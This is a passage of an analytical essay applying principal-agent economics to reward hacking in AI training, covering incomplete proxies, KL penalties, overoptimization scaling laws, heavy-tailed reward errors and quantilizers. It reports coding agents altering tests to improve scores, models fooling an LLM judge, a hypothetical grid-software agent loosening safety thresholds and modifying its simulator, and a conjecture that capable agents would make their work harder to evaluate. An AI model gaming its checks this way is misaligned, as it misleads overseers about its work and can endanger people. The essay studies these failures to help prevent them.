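Each extra unit of either attribute adds less benefit than the last, and a severe shortage of either greatly reduces the benefit. The best combination is x = y = 1, with a benefit of 1.26. If the proxy rewards only clicks and well-being cannot fall below zero, the benefit drops to 0.86. If well-being can fall to −2, the benefit drops to −5.4, and if it can fall to −5, the benefit drops to about −146.

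If the benefit were x + y, the first condition would fail. The system could trade well-being for clicks forever without making the person worse off, because each additional click would be worth as much as the well-being it displaced. An incomplete proxy can also help if the floor on well-being is high. In the original example, a system that starts with 0.2 of each attribute has a benefit of 0.36, and maximizing clicks raises it to 0.86 if well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem therefore shows that the harm has no limit unless something outside the proxy provides one, which does not mean that every incomplete proxy is harmful.

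Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to have the system hold the omitted attributes fixed, if it can, so that it can raise the proxy only by making real improvements. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards the attributes currently worth most for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Both remedies require knowledge of the omitted attributes. A school district could use the second only if it could tell how well its pupils reason, even though it could not write that into a contract.

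### Qualities that one output cannot combine

A system can have plenty of tokens and still be unable to produce some combinations of qualities. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* represents an output as a list of amounts, one for each quality, and constrains how those amounts can combine. In one example, the amount of a desirable quality, x₃, cannot exceed x₁ + x₂, the total amount of two kinds of flaw. For a list of academic references, x₃ might be the number of real papers, and x₁ and x₂ the numbers of two kinds of invented ones.

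In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent could always do more of both tasks by working harder. Here, some combinations are impossible however much computation the AI model uses. More computation produces a longer list, but the constraints apply to proportions, so the list still contains at least as many invented references as real ones. A better AI model could loosen the constraints.

Using several copies of the model can help. Suppose one copy lists real papers along with the first kind of invented reference, and another lists the same real papers along with the second kind. By keeping only the references that appear on both lists, the designer removes the invented ones and gets a list that neither copy could have written.

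A second example concerns the reward instead of the model's abilities. A designer wants a reading list that is half specialist economics papers and half specialist computing papers, but can reward only broad coverage of each field. If a paper that straddles the two fields counts 0.6 towards each, the model will fill the list with such papers, because each counts 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for a specialist paper. The designer can get the specialist papers by rewarding one copy of the model for economics and another for computing, then combining their lists. This resembles splitting a job between two workers and rewarding each separately. The paper reports a small test on reference lists with three OpenAI models, in which combining outputs also made new results possible.

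### A fixed budget and some regard for unmeasured work

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system, the agent in Wang and Huang's March 2026 paper gives some weight to what the proxy omits. The agent divides a fixed budget T of resources, such as computation, among several dimensions of quality. Each dimension improves as it receives more resources, but at a decreasing rate.

Let wᵢ be the true value of dimension i and bᵢ the reward for it. The agent behaves as if the value were

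- λbᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the dimension is measured
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it is not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the reward. The main result is that each unmeasured dimension receives less than its ideal share of the budget. To prove this, suppose one received more than its ideal share. The agent discounts no other dimension more heavily, so all the others would also have to receive more than their ideal shares, and the total would exceed the budget.

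Suppose there are two dimensions, only the first is measured, and the benefit is √t₁ + √t₂. With b₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent gives 80 per cent of the budget to the first dimension and 20 per cent to the second. The benefit is 5 per cent lower than with an equal split, which is the best possible.

The proof requires at least one rewarded dimension. If there is no reward, every weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ, so the relative weights are correct and the agent divides the budget perfectly. This is the flat-wage result again, for an agent that still cares somewhat about the principal's goals.

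Wang and Huang's distortion index, Dᵢ, divides the weight the agent gives a dimension by its true value. They propose calculating it before releasing a system, by examining how the reward model responds to each dimension and asking users what they value. For example, raters may struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a false but pleasant one. If pleasantness and accuracy are equally valuable but their reward weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and λ = 0.8, the indices are 1.4 for pleasantness and 0.6 for accuracy. With the square-root benefit, the agent then devotes 84 per cent of its budget to being pleasant.

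Whether a measured dimension receives too little of the budget depends on how its index compares with the other indices. Wang and Huang claim instead that it receives too little whenever its index is below 1. In the example with one measured dimension, lowering b₁ to 0.5 reduces that dimension's index to 0.75, yet it still receives 69 per cent of the budget instead of the ideal 50, because the other dimension's index is only 0.5. The index also has the same value, 1 − λ, for every unmeasured dimension, so a designer cannot use it to decide which of them most needs a new measure.

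When an AI system uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that might go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose each tool adds one dimension of quality, one pair in ten adds another, and the designer can create only one measure per tool. The measures then cover 69 per cent of the dimensions with ten tools but only 17 per cent with a hundred.

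Wang and Huang's assumptions imply that the share of dimensions measured falls. They don't support the conclusion that reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designer wants, becomes more severe without bound. If all dimensions are equally valuable and the agent gives unmeasured ones half the weight of measured ones, the loss is 5.7 per cent of the possible benefit when a third are measured, 4.8 per cent when 17 per cent are, and 0.5 per cent when 1 per cent are. The loss becomes small because, when almost all dimensions are unmeasured, the agent is choosing mostly among dimensions that it weights correctly relative to one another.

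### What a larger budget changes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute stays at its minimum no matter how many resources become available, whereas in Wang and Huang's it receives too little but usually gains as the budget grows. With the square-root benefit, for instance, its share stays at 20 per cent, so multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies its quality by 10.

A recommender with a small weight on well-being shows where the difference comes from. Suppose it maximizes −e⁻ˣ − m·e⁻ʸ, where m is its weight on well-being relative to clicks, and the floor for well-being is −2.

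| Weight m on well-being | Well-being if x + y ≤ 2 | Benefit | Well-being if x + y ≤ 10 | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −5.4 | −2.0 | −5.4 |
| 0.01 | −1.3 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Giving well-being a weight of 1 per cent removes a little over half of the harm when resources are scarce and nearly all of it when they are plentiful. Further clicks eventually add so little that even a small weight on well-being outweighs them. If well-being has no weight, every additional resource goes to clicks.

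This reassuring result depends on two assumptions. First, the measured work must have diminishing returns in the agent's own objective. If the reward were proportional to clicks, each additional click would be worth the same, and well-being would not rise as resources grew. Second, the weight λ must stay constant as systems become more capable. If developers make systems more capable by training them more on measured rewards, λ may rise too.

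### Whether a single score must distort

Wang and Huang argue that having one evaluator judge the whole result would not avoid these problems. In their view, a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so if quality has N dimensions, only one of them is under control.

Baker's model contradicts this. A single score that weights every task in proportion to its true value has a distortion of zero degrees, and a risk-neutral agent paid on that score does exactly what the principal wants. The same holds in Wang and Huang's own model. If bᵢ = wᵢ for every dimension, the rewards add up to one number, every index equals 1, and the agent divides its budget perfectly. Distortion depends on how many dimensions affect the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

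They confuse information with incentives. A designer cannot tell from one number whether an answer failed because it was inaccurate or because it was unclear, but that number can still give the agent the right incentive to improve both. In practice, evaluators overlook some qualities and misjudge others, and when values are not constant, the score has to weight the qualities correctly at every point the agent might reach. These are good reasons to expect distortion, but they are faults in a particular score and do not follow from using a single score.

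Wang and Huang's paper is a preprint with proofs and no experiments. It predicts that giving the same model more tools will lower the quality of the work that nobody evaluates, which would be fairly easy to test. Its most alarming claim is a conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent would begin to use part of its budget to make its work harder to evaluate, because improving the work further would bring too little reward. More capability could then leave the principal worse off. Wang and Huang argue that the returns to honest work and to manipulation must cross at some budget, but they have not proved that the agent would do only honest work below that point and turn to manipulation above it.

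## Weaker optimization as the counterpart of weaker pay

An agent with no cost of effort behaves the same way at a bonus rate of 0.01 as at 100. A designer who wants its response to depend on the size of the reward has to add a cost, and for language models the usual choice is a KL penalty. To calculate the KL divergence, divide the probability of each output under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over the trained model's outputs. The result, in units called nats, is zero if the two models behave identically. Training then maximizes

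b × (average proxy reward) − (KL divergence),

where b is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. Many papers instead multiply the divergence by a coefficient β, which is 1/b.

This problem has a known solution, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain reward hacking in diffusion models. The best trained model produces each output with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(b × proxy reward). Suppose the starting model produces two answers equally often, and one has a proxy reward one point higher. After training, the higher-scoring answer is 1.1 times as likely as the other if b is 0.1, 2.7 times if b is 1, and about 22,000 times if b is 10.

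### The Gaussian case

The proofreading system shows how the penalty acts as a cost of effort. Let x now be the quality of its work on spelling and y that of its work on facts, both relative to the starting model's average. Suppose x and y are normally distributed across attempts, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The proxy reward is x alone.

Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(bx) moves its centre without changing its spread. Training therefore raises average x by b and changes average y by bρ. With more attributes, let Σ be the table of their variances and covariances in the starting model, and let g list their weights in the score. Training shifts the averages by

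b·Σg,

and the KL divergence is ½b²(g·Σg).

A human agent with quadratic costs responds to a bonus by b·K⁻¹g, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost function. The two responses match if K = Σ⁻¹. With two attributes, the cross term of Σ⁻¹ is −ρ/(1 − ρ²), which is positive when ρ is negative. A negative correlation therefore acts like substitution between efforts, and a positive one like complementarity. If ρ = −0.5, each unit gained in spelling comes with a loss of half a unit in facts, the same rate at which the teacher with k = 0.5 gave up reasoning for basic skills.

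The correlation reflects the starting model's existing behavior, though, and need not mean that doing both tasks is difficult. The model may have learned from some editors who checked only spelling and others who checked only facts. Rewarding spelling then makes it imitate the spelling specialists more often, even if it could easily do both jobs. Adding examples from editors who do both could change the correlation, whereas a school district has no comparable way to change a teacher's cost function.

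A designer can also estimate the displacement in advance. Whether or not the distribution is normal, a small rise in b changes the average of any quality in proportion to that quality's covariance with the score among the current model's answers to the same prompt. An expert could check the facts in a few hundred answers and see whether the high-scoring ones tend to be less accurate. Baker warned that correlation is a poor way to judge a performance measure, because outside luck can move both the measure and the benefit. Here the variation comes from the model's own choice of answers, so the covariance predicts the effect of a small change, though the designer needs a new sample after a large one.

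### Nobody bears the KL cost

A teacher's effort is a burden to her, and the school district pays her for it through her salary. A KL penalty, unlike effort, is just a number in a training program, and a high one leaves nobody worse off. Training also uses computing, which costs money, but that expense is separate from the penalty. The designer should therefore count only the benefit when choosing b.

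Suppose the benefit is x + wy. Training changes it by b(1 + wρ). The factor 1 + wρ matches the numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for one measured and one unmeasured task, which is the value of measured effort minus the value of what it displaces. In their formula, the size of this factor helps set the best bonus, but here only its sign matters. The best b is as large as possible if the factor is positive and zero if it is negative. With ρ = −0.5 and w = 1, the designer should raise b without limit. If the KL penalty were a cost that somebody bore, the best b would be 0.5.

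An intermediate b can be best only if the benefits diminish or the harm grows as training goes on. The recommender example in the previous section had such a benefit, 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, in which a severe shortage of either quality does great damage. Applied to the proofreading system, it gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Change in y at b = 1 | Best b | b above which training does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
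| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.34 | 3.38 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no limit | none |

Competition between the two qualities therefore justifies a low b only if the loss of y becomes more serious as it grows or further gains in x become less valuable.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result, called Goldilocks' Law. Its optimization pressure, λ, is this b. Even when a designer can convey very little information about what she wants, some proxy reward and some positive b do better than the starting level. Under other conditions, including an extremely capable agent, unlimited pressure on the same kind of proxy leads to catastrophe. The theorem establishes that such a b exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain is.

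### How overoptimization looks in experiments

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training strongly optimizes such a proxy for human preferences. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They then trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model.

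As a language model trained against a proxy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

d(α − β log d),

where α and β here are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the gold score peaks at about 14 per cent of the KL divergence at which the entire gain would be gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

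If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, training partly selects for answers whose noise happens to be high. When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, only half of each extra point of proxy score is a gain in true reward. But the true reward still rises with every increase in b, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in the gold score must have some other cause, such as a different kind of noise or answers that exploit the proxy's faults.

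They also varied the KL penalty. For a given divergence from the starting model, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with one proxy size and one language model size.

A KL budget that works for one model may not work for another, though Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence in language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, when training lacked a penalty tied to the starting model, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

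The most recent work asks how large the budget should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model cannot help, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

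Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 more nats of divergence. If data are the limiting factor, doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The derivation assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for real reward models. Still, the good fit suggests that returns to plain comparison data diminish quickly.

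### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before it has fully optimized the proxy. It limits how much the agent changes, but the reward still determines the direction of the change.

The proofreading system shows why this can work. In the earlier version of the example, x (spelling) started at 0.3 and y (facts) at 0.4, and x + y could not exceed 1. The system can raise x to 0.6 without lowering y. After that, every further comment on spelling replaces one on a fact. If facts are worth twice as much as spelling, the benefit rises from 1.1 to 1.4 at x = 0.6, then falls to 1.0 as y drops to 0. A designer who stops the optimization at x = 0.6 therefore gets the highest benefit on this path.

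In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in small simulated worlds such as grid mazes. They gave an agent a proxy that mixed the true reward with a random one and increased the optimization pressure step by step. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. They explain this by the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which resembles Baker's measure of distortion. If the angle is below 90 degrees, training at first raises both rewards. When the agent reaches a limit on what it can do, training continues along that limit, in a new direction that may lower the true reward.

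The stopping rule needs an upper bound on the angle. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below the fastest possible gain multiplied by the sine of that bound. If the bound is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest possible gain.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments but sacrificed between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. This loss occurs because the rule guards against every true reward within the permitted angle, including many that would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small, but a designer who sets the bound too low loses the guarantee. The method is therefore safest, and sacrifices the least reward, when the designer already has a good proxy and knows it.

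The point at which training stops may matter more in practice than the penalty does. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a KL coefficient of 0.04 is typical when a program checks the answers, and a coefficient of 1 is far above the usual values. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty applies to the whole answer, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 72 billion at a coefficient of 0.04 (b = 25) and by 2.7 at a coefficient of 1 (b = 1). At 0.04, a training run would probably end long before it reached the ideal solution.

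### When a KL penalty fails

The penalty depends on how much more likely an output has become, regardless of the harm it does. As Gao and colleagues note, a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines a training method in which a model answers a question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. The method also penalizes changes to the model's output, and the penalty adds up over tokens. Changing only the last few tokens so that every attempt ends alike therefore incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole chain of reasoning, and it can raise the reward without improving the reasoning.

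Rare but enormous errors in the reward cause a more basic failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the starting model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some trained model earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the true benefit is light-tailed, such a model may be no more useful than the starting model.

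For example, suppose a proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A model that raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 2 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.006 from the starting model. Raising the probability of exceeding a million from one in a trillion to one in a million adds the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00001. If the reward were normally distributed with variance 1, the same gain would need a divergence of 2. With a heavy-tailed reward, the model can therefore behave like the starting model almost always and very occasionally produce an output whose score is badly wrong.

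Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true benefit, and the possible benefit has no upper bound, the true benefit grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed in samples of up to 30,000 sequences. They also searched for sequences that trick the larger model into giving high scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by only about 0.03, so the trick was hardly worth learning. These results are reassuring about the two models, but they do not show that the errors were independent of quality, an assumption Kwa and colleagues doubt. Rewards that depend on events in the outside world may well have heavier tails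 than the output of a reward model.

One remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergence penalizes making rare outputs common more heavily. In the example with probability 1/t², the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at about 0.69 however extreme the target, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, the gold score rose and then declined under a KL penalty but was steadier under a Rényi penalty. Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed themselves in some of these tests, so the results show that the remedy can work where the problem exists, but not how common the problem is.

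### Capped rewards and quantilizers

Capping each output's score also prevents this failure, because no output can then earn an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues show that the cap has to apply to single outputs. If the designer instead limits how much the average reward can count, the model can still reach a high average through rare, extreme outputs, and it has a stronger incentive to keep the KL divergence near zero.

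A cap on the reward can protect unmeasured work too. Suppose the publisher gives the proofreading system no credit for spelling above x = 0.6. The system no longer has a reason to take comments away from facts, but it might still do so, because without a cost of effort it is indifferent between all the ways of reaching the cap. Even a small KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the starting behaviour, y = 0.4. Together, the cap and the penalty can preserve the default that any uncapped reward would have destroyed. To set the cap well, however, the publisher has to know roughly where spelling begins to displace facts.

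A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the actions a starting model might choose by score and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighted by their starting probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting model, so with q = 1 per cent the limit is 100 times. If the starting model ruins an article once in a million attempts, this quantilizer ruins one at most once in 10,000.

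Getting this guarantee means accepting a lower measured reward. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while a model trained with a KL penalty would reach 3.03 at the same divergence of 4.6 nats. The guarantee also weakens over a series of separate choices. After ten picks from the top 1 per cent it offers no protection, because a particular sequence could become 100¹⁰ times as likely.

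Limiting the damage also doesn't ensure a benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that, like a quantilizer, chooses at random among all actions above a threshold score. If the errors in the score are independent of the true benefit and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average benefit falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. A designer who raises the threshold by making q very small therefore gives up the quantilizer's protection and may gain nothing.

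### Neglected quality in AI output

In experiments with a gold reward model, researchers know the true reward by construction. In other settings, a developer has to find a way to judge what the reward omitted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two examples from mathematics: models that focus too much on the required format when a simple rule sets the reward, and models that learn to fool another language model acting as judge.

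Programming resembles the case of the teacher and her tests. Automated tests show whether code produces the expected results, but they do not directly measure whether another programmer could understand or change it. Marklund and colleagues point to recent reports of coding agents that altered the tests to improve their scores. They also imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and modifies the simulator. This improves its score but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

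These are mostly cases of gaming, which fits Baker's theory of distorted measures. They do not show that a reward for passing tests diverts effort from writing readable code. To test that, a developer could train copies of one starting model with different values of b and have programmers review the code without knowing which copy wrote it. If the copies with a higher b passed more tests without gaming them but wrote less readable code, the result would resemble effort substitution. If readability stayed the same, the reviewers would have found no sign of substitution.

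### Weaker optimization, better measurement or fewer actions

Weakening optimization reduces good changes along with bad ones. *GARDO* points out that a uniform KL penalty restrains the model even where the proxy ranks two outputs correctly and so does no harm. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an AI system limits the value it can produce.

Better measurement can make the restraint unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one adjusted so that it does not overrate unfamiliar answers. Adding a KL penalty gave much better results with the ordinary model but worse results with the adjusted one. In the gradient-regularization experiments, steering training towards regions where the reward model tends to be more accurate also outperformed a KL penalty across several tasks. However, a GPT model judged the answers in the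 tests that used human preferences, so part of the evidence relies on another proxy.

A small example shows how measurement and optimization interact. Let x be real quality and z the degree of score exploitation. In the starting model, x and z are independent and each has a variance of 1. The benefit is x − z², so a little exploitation does little harm, but the harm grows rapidly as exploitation increases.

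| What the designer does | Best b | Gain at the best b |
|---|---|---|
| Scores x + z | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scores x + ½z | 2 | 1 |
| Makes z impossible to change | no limit | no limit |

Improving the measure by halving its weight on exploitation quadruples the possible gain, but the designer gets less than half of the new gain if she leaves b at 0.5. A better measure is useful mainly because it permits stronger optimization. Similarly, a test that is harder to coach for justifies a higher bonus for teachers.

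The last row corresponds to banning a side activity. A developer can keep the tests on a machine that the coding agent cannot write to, which removes one way of cheating without weakening the reward for good code. Like the ban on coaching, this works only for actions that the designer can identify and does not want. Marklund and colleagues add that a designer can usually patch a failure once she knows of it, but a capable agent in a complex environment can fail in too many other ways for anyone to list in advance.

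They suggest that the designer keep learning what people want while the system operates, by giving it feedback and letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This resembles the repeated revision of the proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. A designer who can keep correcting the measure can safely use a higher b than one who has to set the measure in advance.
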